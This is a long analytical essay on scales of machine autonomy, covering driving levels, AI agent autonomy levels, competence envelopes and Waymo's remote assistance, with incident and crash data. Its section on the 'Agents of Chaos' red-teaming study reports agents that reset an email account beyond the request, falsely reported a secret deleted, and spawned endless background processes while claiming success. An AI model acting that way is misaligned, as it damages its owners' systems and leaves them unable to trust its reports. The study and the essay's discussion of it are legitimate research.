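The most familiar scale of autonomy is the one for driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body, defines six levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 car has a single automated aid, and a Level 2 car combines several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3 the car handles all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver in those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

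These numbers combine what the car does, whether a person has to watch, and where the car can go. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 mainly changes whether a person has to watch, while the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the car can go. Few engineers would call a driverless shuttle that circles one parking lot (Level 4) more capable than a car that can steer itself from New York to Los Angeles while its driver watches (Level 2).

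Ordinary cars also change level during a trip. When a driver turns on lane-keeping and automatic speed control for the highway and turns them off in town, the car goes from Level 0 to Level 2 and back.

Robotaxis are a more disputed case. When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it can request guidance from a remote employee. After a US Senate hearing in February 2026, the self-driving safety expert Phil Koopman wrote in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that one could make a case that the car reverts to Level 2 for "a few tens of seconds" before resuming Level 4. He reads the SAE standard as allowing such shifts mid-journey, and he reasons that an employee who tells the car the color of a traffic light has done part of the driving. Waymo had told the senators that its vehicles are always in charge of driving and that the employee's answer is just one additional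 input, to which Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input.

The pedal example shows that supplying a single input can count as driving, but not that it always does. Neither Level 2 nor Level 4 fits the episode well. A Level 2 driver has to stay engaged throughout, whereas the assistant only answers a question about a light while the car watches for pedestrians. Level 4 implies that nobody needs to intervene, but the car was waiting for help. A regulator would learn more by asking how often the cars call for help, how much the assistant can see, and what happens when the assistant's answer is wrong.

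### What the defenders of levels can show

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) fixed the worst fault of the single scale 13 years before the essay appeared. It divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The car in the example above has a high level at the first stage and a low level at the last, and the tractor has the reverse, so neither has to be ranked higher overall. Designers choose the levels mainly by their effect on human performance, then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors.

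Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is almost exactly the essay's reply to Myth 6. The essay does not cite their paper, although Sheridan co-wrote it. The essay's criticism that levels lump different functions together is fair for the 1978 list and the roadmaps that the Board criticized, but not for their model.

Levels also have some predictive value. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) pooled data from 18 experiments, counting a system as more automated if it automated later stages of the work or automated a stage to a higher level. While everything ran normally, people with more automation performed better and had less work. But they also knew less about what was going on, and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when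 the machine chose actions rather than only analyzing information. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It has become a standard finding, and Johnson (2025) cites it as a reason to look for intermediate or adaptive levels.

This supports the scale, since levels that measured nothing could not predict anything. But it counts against the roadmap, which assumes that each step improves on the last. The lumberjack effect means that a step up can make normal operation better and emergencies worse. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls a related problem the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed. People may therefore be least able to help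 when a system is just below full automation, on the rare occasions when they are needed. SAE's Level 3 depends on a driver in that position. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Sheridan, 2018) criticizes the level's definition and analyzes ways to improve it.

Which function a designer automates can also matter more than how many. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had people do a control task with different divisions of labor. Performance in normal conditions improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who no longer did that part recovered less well from a failure. Automating the choice between options made people more aware of the situation and reduced their workload, but improved performance only slightly. When person and computer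 generated the options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone. These results don't fit a simple rule that more automation means less awareness, and they support the essay's objection that levels treat different kinds of work alike.

David Kaber, one of the two experimenters, later questioned levels-of-automation models in general. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his critique opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about whether research methods had fallen behind the technology. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley also kept levels, but treated them as one of several design choices,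 including which function to automate and when.

Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism. In twenty years of studying complex process control in realistic simulators, they had found such models of little use in predicting how operators would perform. When the pair later ran a simulator study, defenders of the models objected that it had too little statistical power to detect the lumberjack effect and played down what the expert operators themselves reported. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence against one, but the experiments that do find it used simplified tasks, which are a poor guide to a control room. The lumberjack effect therefore has good support in the laboratory, but its size among trained professionals is uncertain.

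### Scales for AI agents

AI agents built on language models have led to new scales of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares four of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank agents by how many tasks they can perform without oversight. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues ranks the AI's role, from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank the user's role instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has a shorter scale, on which the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. This scale is close to a condensed version of Sheridan's list.

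The same level number means different things on different scales. Morris and colleagues place collaboration between a person and an AI as equals at Level 3, while collaboration is Level 2 on the scale of user roles.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the SAE levels. They argue that it helps governance, because without gradations regulators might apply the same rules to very different agents, burdening the harmless ones or neglecting the dangerous ones. The adaptation has a flaw at the intermediate level, where an agent can perform "the majority of tasks" by itself. This makes sense for a car, because driving consists of a fairly definite list of tasks, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose agent, so nobody can say what a majority would be. Counting tasks also mixes autonomy with generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel otherwise treat as a separate dimension.

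The ordering problem also appears in another scale derived from the driving levels. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) puts grammar checkers at Level 1, where software supports a person's work and changes nothing without approval. It notes that these tools now often correct errors without asking, but still places them at Level 1. A robot vacuum cleaner, which needs human help to get past new obstacles, is at Level 2. The grammar checker acts without permission on something trivial, while the vacuum cleaner does a larger job but needs help, so their order depends on which of those facts matters more.

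The most developed of the new scales avoids part of this trouble by basing its levels on what the user does. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. They illustrate this with an imagined agent whose model, tools and computer are fixed. The user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

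| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks in parallel | Edits the plan and the results, or takes over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
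| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on the report's format | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Finds data, analyzes it and delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log or shuts the agent off |

Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to build their own skills, and they think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Because they do not present the top level as the goal, their table is not the kind of roadmap the Board criticized.

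The scale also meets several of the essay's objections. It is about people from the start. It covers teamwork, because the levels differ in how agent and user communicate, and at Level 2 the two work at the same time. It also gives designers some guidance, since each level has its own controls, such as an editable plan or an emergency off-switch. But much of the hard design work remains. Feng and colleagues leave open, among other questions, when an agent should consult its user and how to stop a bored approver from agreeing to everything.

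The objections about measurement still apply. A single agent can have different arrangements for different functions, for example if the user observes its web searches but has to approve its purchases. The order of the roles can also fail. Many experienced users run Claude Code as a programming agent that never asks for approval but that they can interrupt and redirect at any time. Such an agent looks like Level 5 because it never asks, but like Level 3 because the user can redirect it. How often the agent turns to the user and how easily the user can step in are separate quantities, like sensing and acting in the earlier example, so somebody has to weigh one against the other to assign a level.

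An agent's measured level still depends on its capability. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent counts as Level 5. If not, the tester adds the kind of help an approver gives, then the kind a consultant gives, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with consultation. The agent is at Level 5 with a threshold of 50%, Level 4 with a threshold of 80%, and Level 3 with a threshold of 90%.

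The level now depends on an arbitrary threshold, and the test measures self-sufficiency. A very capable agent would score Level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask before every step, although its autonomy is low by the definition that Feng and colleagues started from. To apply that definition, a tester would have to record how often the agent asks for help, whether or not it needs it, and what the user can change.

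Feng and colleagues would use these levels in "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment. This largely answers the essay's objection about context, but a certificate would not name the task. With the same browser and tools, an agent can summarize a news article or empty a bank account. Level 4 is safe for both tasks only if the agent can tell which one needs the user's approval, and Feng and colleagues list that as another open question.

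## Whether autonomy belongs to the machine or to the machine in its setting

In reply to Myth 3, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy lies in the interaction of machine, work and situation, not in a "widget" that an engineer can build and install. In their view, it is a mistake for a certificate to assign a level of autonomy to an agent as if it were a property of the agent itself, like the voltage of a battery.

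A military drone that flies home by itself when its radio link fails needs software to plot a route, but it also needs a satellite signal to locate itself, an accurate map, enough fuel and an open runway. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the drone can no longer get home, even though the drone itself is intact. No part of the drone, including its route-planning software, contains the ability to get home.

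The software still matters in a way that the runway does not, because it distinguishes this drone from one that circles until its fuel runs out. The argument for Myth 3 shows that no single component is enough for autonomy, but it does not show that every part of the work system contributes equally.

### The misnomer argument

Under Myth 4, Bradshaw and colleagues call the phrase "autonomous system" a misnomer. No machine or person is autonomous if the word means competent at everything, but almost any machine is if competence at one task in one setting is enough. A home thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm for years without help or permission, at least until it drifts out of calibration. A buyer therefore learns something from the word "autonomous" only when somebody names the task and the setting.

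The word "fluent" works the same way. A person is always fluent in a particular language, so a job advertisement for "a fluent candidate" would be useless unless readers already knew which language it meant.

A machine's competence envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs adequately. For the machines the essay discusses, the envelope reflects the designer's assumptions about what the machine will do and where. A thermostat designed for heated rooms in a home would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues add that people set most machines' goals in advance, so these machines can work very well without supervision inside the envelope but fail badly when the context changes.

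A little arithmetic shows which part of this belongs to the machine. Suppose a machine meets several kinds of situation, which make up fractions *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of its work, and succeeds in them at rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. Its overall success rate is

*R* = *f*₁*r*₁ + *f*₂*r*₂ + …

A delivery robot that completes 99% of its trips on dry pavement and 20% on snow would complete about 95% of all its trips in a town where 5% are on snow, and about 60% in a town where half are. The success rate on each surface is a property of the robot, but the overall rate also depends on how many of the town's trips are on snow.

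The essay is therefore right that an overall figure for autonomy is not a property of the machine alone. But the list of success rates comes close to being a property of the machine, because what it does well and badly can stay much the same from place to place. A seller can therefore give that list to a buyer in a different town.

The essay's other main example, a Navy SEAL, illustrates dependence on other people rather than limited competence. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a SEAL relies on his teammates for functions that no individual can perform, and that the team relies on the wider Navy mission and on other units nearby. Similarly, two movers may both be experts at moving pianos, but neither can carry one downstairs alone. People still usually think of a SEAL as highly autonomous, because his operations are sensitive and depend on his own knowledge and reasoning. The word is useful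 here even without a full specification, since it distinguishes him from a recruit who waits for orders, and listeners know roughly which missions the speaker has in mind.

### Whether the point is trivial

An engineer might object that nobody means unlimited autonomy. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, autonomy makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. The driving levels also set limits, since a Level 4 car can do without a driver only in certain conditions. If the experts already include the setting, none of them holds the belief that Myth 4 refutes.

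Bradshaw and colleagues defend the point by describing the consequences of ignoring it. They worry that people in authority who forget that self-sufficiency is relative to a situation will concentrate on fixing the machine's autonomy when the problem is a mismatch between the machine and the job.

The Board had found that the word "autonomy" led some military leaders to imagine computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action. These leaders overlooked the limits that designers had set on the machines, though they did not claim that any machine could do everything. The mistake made them too cautious, and in some cases their fear held back adoption. Competing definitions of autonomy had also confused developers, the officers who buy equipment and the commanders who use it.

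Forgetting the setting can also make people too confident. The Board pointed out that most experience with American unmanned systems came from places where no enemy could contest the air. A commander who judged drones by their record in Iraq and Afghanistan, without considering the setting, would expect the same performance against an opponent able to shoot them down, jam them or hack them. Some opponents used much simpler methods. One photograph in the Board's report shows a concrete block that someone had dropped in front of a culvert to keep robots out, while a bomb-disposal technician in a protective suit approaches on foot. In 2025, a power cut similarly stopped robotaxis on streets they normally handled well.

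These cases show that the setting matters and that people overlook it, but they are weak evidence that the word "autonomous" is to blame. According to the Board, no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the services fielded it. Nobody had properly measured the envelopes, and the urgency of two wars explains that better than the word does. Commanders would have wanted more drones overhead than planners had expected even if nobody had called the drones autonomous.

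Using systems outside their envelope sometimes helped. The Board reported that troops had used unmanned systems in unanticipated ways "with great benefits". It regarded the arming of surveillance drones, which let one aircraft both find and strike a target, as essentially a revolutionary new capability. A strict rule limiting machines to what their designers had in mind would have prevented some of these uses.

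So Myth 4 is close to trivial as a claim about what "autonomous" means, but more useful as a warning to buyers. It gives them reason to ask which tasks the machine can do, under what conditions, and who has tested it in those conditions.

### Buying the software separately

The Board condemned efforts to define autonomy as a widget, and wrote that nobody should treat it as a black box "that can be discussed separately from the vehicle and the mission". Yet the same report's advice on buying unmanned systems seems very close to treating autonomy as a widget. It advised the services to separate the autonomy software from the vehicle. The government would own a software package with published interfaces and supply it to whichever company built the vehicle.

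One reason for the advice was that software is cheaper to upgrade than an airframe, and the armed forces would have to keep their existing drones for a long time. Another was that when a single program developed both, its managers worked to hardware milestones and gave too little attention to software decisions. With published interfaces, any contractor or laboratory could improve the software without going back to the original developer. The Board listed several projects of this kind, including a Navy control unit that could operate multiple vehicles of different types.

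Distinguishing code from capability resolves most of the tension. A truck maker can buy an engine from another company, but the truck's towing capacity depends on the engine, brakes, tires and frame together, and on how steep the road is. Similarly, the Navy can buy navigation software as a separate item, but how well a boat navigates on its own also depends on the boat, its sensors and the sea.

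The Board also wanted a stock of "platform-independent" cognitive functions, which leaves some tension. Suppose a landing program assumes that an aircraft stops within 500 meters. On a heavier aircraft, the same program could plan a landing that runs off the end of the runway. An interface that passed along only speed and position would not reveal the assumption. Anyone who moves the software to a new vehicle therefore needs to know the software's operating limits and test it again. Still, if the software works well on many vehicles, much of the competence moves with it, more than the essay's argument against treating autonomy as a widget suggests.

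### General-purpose models

Language models are the hardest case for Myths 3 and 4. An AI company trains a model once and sells access to it as a component, which customers connect to their email, code or sensor data. The essay's premise that most machines have predefined tasks and goals does not fit general-purpose models, because their developers, unlike the designer of a thermostat, do not have a list of everything customers will ask the model to do.

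The setting still matters for a machine with broad abilities, but the range of settings in which it works is harder to identify, because users can no longer infer it from the designer's intentions and have to find it by testing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests how dependably strong models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

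Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter standard required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the versions in a family. The same five models met it for 85.8% of families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, they passed every family.

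Two models with the same accuracy can require different amounts of checking. Suppose model A always fails the same 3 questions out of 100 and always gets the others right, while model B has a random 3% chance of error each time it answers any question. Both average 97% on a single try. If someone asks every question four times, A is right every time on 97 of them, but B is right every time on only about 89 (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). A's user can learn which questions to avoid, whereas B's user has to check every answer because the errors could be anywhere.

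The best real models resemble B in that no task family was beyond them, but they are also a little like A because their errors clustered. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers in the test, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than with text and symbols. Knowing whether a task involves reading text or pictures is therefore useful for judging reliability. But even knowing that the task is to count objects in a photograph does not settle whether the model will count correctly in a particular photograph, or do so again tomorrow. This supports the essay's view that unqualified claims of competence mislead people. It also makes the remedy harder, because an honest description of the envelope has to include an error rate as well as a task and a setting.

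The scores probably make the models look less dependable on easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, and they favored questions where a failure would look absurd. An ordinary sample of easy questions would include many that every model always gets right.

Another result counts against a strong reading of Myth 3. Among 12 of the models, the share of families answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Every model faced the same questions in a single turn, without tools, so the difference must come from the models rather than the setting. A machine's internal properties can therefore matter a great deal, although they never determine by themselves how well it will do a job.

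### Agents that do not know their limits

When nobody can specify in advance the full range of tasks and conditions a machine can handle, it would help if the machine recognized when a task was beyond it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that the AI agents they studied could not do this reliably.

The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and tools. Each agent ran continuously on its own isolated virtual machine. It had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line, and it could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. Shapira and colleagues described 11 cases in which the agents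 failed and five in which they withstood an attack.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. The reset wiped Ash's own mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

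Other agents turned brief requests in conversation into background processes with no stopping condition, then reported success and moved on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a "self-model", a working sense of their own competence and resources. They borrow Mirsky's scale, on which a Level 3 agent notices when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. In their view, the OpenClaw agents took actions appropriate to Level 4 with the understanding of Level 2, so they had more freedom than ability.

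The study was a search for counterexamples, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. The software was at an early stage, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6. The agents also recognized some of their limits. They passed suspicious emails on to their owners, and they often asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. An agent named Jarvis shared storage with the email server, so it could technically have altered stored messages, but it refused to bypass the normal email interface despite repeated attempts to persuade it. Because the agents missed their limits in other situations, an owner would find it hard to decide when to watch them.

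### One model in different agents

*Agents of Chaos* also shows how much an agent's behavior depends on what surrounds the model. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, and it wiped its mail setup from the command line instead. The same model could have removed the email and left the account alone if it had been given an ordinary delete function, and it could not have wiped the setup without command-line access, however poor its judgment.

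Even the agents' initiative depended partly on a timer. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check a list and act on anything that needs attention. Otherwise the agent mostly waits until somebody writes to it or a scheduled task starts. These mechanisms were faulty during the study, and most of the supposedly autonomous actions still involved a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. A timer connected to a model without tools would produce only a paragraph of text every half hour, which counts against treating the timer as a widget that supplies autonomy. Even after Shapira and colleagues repaired their setup, the agents did not make and pursue their own plans without explicit instructions, so the timer only partly explains how much initiative they showed.

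Two agents with the same model and similar tools could also act differently. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and a researcher asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged work summaries on Discord, Doug warned that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira adopted the more cautious policy. Each agent had its own memory and earlier conversations with the researcher, which may explain why they first responded differently. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so one pair of responses cannot show whether the setting or chance caused the difference. Mira's later change is better evidence that the setting matters, because it directly followed Doug's warning.

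The researchers saw a further hint of this while installing the software. When an OpenClaw agent got stuck, they often turned to a coding agent such as Claude Code, working directly on the same virtual machine, and it usually had more success. The coding agents may have used different models, so the setting may not explain the difference. A proper experiment would keep the model fixed, vary the tools, permissions and memory one at a time, and repeat every task many times.

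Little of the "inherent" technical capability that Zheng and colleagues rate in an agent is inherent to its model, although in rating it they seem to take the opposite view from the essay. An agent needs to be able to call tools to reach the third of their five capability levels, so a company can raise an agent's rating by connecting the same model to a database. They also write that an agentic application's behavior can come from several parts working together, and that nobody can attribute it to one part in isolation. The rating therefore applies to the assembled agent, and a company needs to rate the agent again when it changes the assembly.

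## Whether a machine that can work alone still needs people

The people who work with a machine are part of its setting too. Myth 5 is the belief that once engineers achieve full autonomy, people and machines will no longer have to collaborate. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to early projects meant to replace people.

In the 1990s, NASA developed Remote Agent, software to direct unmanned spacecraft on distant missions. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and longer to reach the outer planets. If a valve sticks during a maneuver, a controller's response to the report may arrive most of an hour too late. The delay can also make a spacecraft miss an unexpected chance to observe something. NASA therefore designed Remote Agent to work with no human in the loop.

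The US Navy's "Human Systems Integration" program began with the belief that more autonomous machines would save money by letting the Navy run large ships with smaller crews, since salaries are the largest cost of most systems that combine people and technology. Bradshaw and colleagues call this shortsighted. They ask what could be more troublesome to a group under time pressure than a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They don't report what happened to the Navy's crews or how well the ships performed, so the example illustrates the belief but isn't evidence against it.

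### Limits and joint work

The essay's reply to Myth 5 combines two claims about why people have held crucial roles in drone, rover and underwater missions. The first is that they did so partly to make up for what machines can't yet do (the limits claim). The second is that they did so partly because joint effort was, "or should have been", an intrinsic part of the mission (the joint-work claim).

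If people are needed only to make up for machines' limits, the human share of the work should shrink toward nothing as machines improve, but some of it will remain if part of the work is joint by nature. Someone who scrubs plates before loading a weak dishwasher will stop after buying a better one. A language tutor, however good, still needs a student, because the job is to get the student talking.

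The words "or should have been" make the joint-work claim hard to test. If a mission went well without joint planning, someone defending the claim could still say there should have been some. A fairer test is to list what people still do in a job that machines already do well, and ask whether a better machine would take over each task.

### How remote assistance works

Robotaxis carry passengers on public streets with nobody at the wheel, but their operators still use remote assistance, in which human staff answer a car's requests for guidance without steering it. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote assistance.

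Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's reply to Markey gives more detail about its robotaxis. A request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
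2. The request goes to a free assistant with certification for that kind of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others concern a path around an obstacle.
3. The software keeps control of the car while it waits. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
4. Otherwise the assistant reviews the situation and replies, on average within seconds of the request.
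5. The software checks the advice against current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.
6. The assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

Nobody watches a Waymo car throughout its trip. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. It also has a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, though Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

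Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 17. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though fewer are in traffic at any moment because some are parked or charging. Mileage accounts for this. The fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles per assistant hour. A taxi driver averaging 15 miles an hour would need almost 23 hours to drive that far.

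For robotaxis, something like the Navy's hope has come true. The drone patrols that the Defense Science Board described could each require 170 people, while one remote assistant can serve dozens of cars. Waymo also employs or contracts mechanics, electricians, cleaners and depot staff, but ordinary taxi fleets need many of these workers too.

The fleet has grown since February, reaching about 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects its staffing to change as the software improves. It told Markey that requests per mile had already fallen materially, but did not say by how much.

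### The San Francisco power cut

One assistant can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the consequences in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot. It had already begun returning cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at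 its own facilities.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of the kind California counts, which last two minutes or more and in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, staff or others had to retrieve the car.

The 96% figure includes cars that drove on after an assistant replied, so it does not show that the cars coped without people. The total of 1,593 is also an imperfect measure of trouble at dark lights. According to Waymo, it may include stops caused by heavy traffic or other drivers' erratic behavior, and only a review of each stop could confirm that the car needed help.

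A rough calculation shows how a staff that is ample on an ordinary day can fall so far behind. The fleet and staff sizes are from February, but the request rates are invented because Waymo does not publish them. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. This creates 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps an average of 25 of the 70 assistants busy. If the requests are independent, the number busy will seldom exceed 40.

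Now suppose the power fails around 800 of the cars, and each of these meets a dark light after every two minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars keep about 20 assistants busy, which leaves 50. In general, if *n* cars share *c* assistants who are all constantly busy, and each answer takes *s* seconds, the assistants give *c*/*s* answers per second between them. Each car therefore gets one answer every *ns*/*c* seconds. It spends *d* seconds of that time driving and *s* seconds being served, and the remainder in the queue:

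wait = *ns*/*c* − *d* − *s*

With these numbers, a car waits 800 × 30/50 − 120 − 30 = 330 seconds, or five and a half minutes, at each dark light for a 30-second answer. Answering without delay would take about 160 assistants. If the cars instead sent a request at only one dark light in four, the work would occupy about 47 assistants and the long queues would disappear.

Waymo chose the second kind of remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. If the cars could handle the intersections on their own, requiring confirmation was a form of under-reliance, and Waymo partly caused its own shortage of assistants. But the filing doesn't show how often assistants told a car to wait, so outsiders can't judge how much danger the confirmations prevented.

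Either way, the power cut supports the limits claim, because the cars needed people for a judgment that better software could make.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

People can also make a machine's decisions worse. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

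The software had made similar mistakes before. Waymo had recalled its cars in December because some that had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus turned off its lights or withdrew its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Asking the assistant could have caught such an error, but here the car had already made the right decision, and the assistant's answer led it to make the wrong one.

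School-bus incidents continued after the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on November 9 that the regulator was reviewing whether the software update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo answered that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete count of errors because someone has to record each violation and issue the citation.

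*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on all seven companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is a good argument. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer to a question that its own software couldn't settle.

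Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, with about half of them in the Philippines. It was also the only one where a substantial share of assistants lacked a US driver's license. The average one-way message delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across companies. None of this explains the Austin error well, since the assistant was in Michigan. The report cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. A person takes seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second in transmission matters less than the quality of the answer.

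Every company refused to disclose how often its assistants step in, which is the finding most relevant to Myth 5. Waymo told the senator that the raw number of requests was not material, because its cars resolve most of them before an assistant answers. That is a reason to publish a better number, such as how many times per thousand miles a car follows a person's advice. California's count of two-minute stops comes fairly close, but Waymo normally treats it as confidential and made an exception for the power cut. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check any claim by the companies that their cars need people less each year.

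### Crash records

Crashes are easier to count, and the evidence on them favors Waymo's cars. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an independent comparison covering 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

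Companies report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. The cars' crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Deciding what a reasonable person would report involves judgment, but only a large error in that judgment could erase a difference of 68%.

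Waymo's safety page has a newer comparison covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or roughly 3 instead of 58. Waymo chose the method, and its injury-crash figure relies on an estimate that people fail to report 32% of such crashes. The serious-injury figure does not include this correction. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes in its own, older data, so Waymo's 82% figure is credible.

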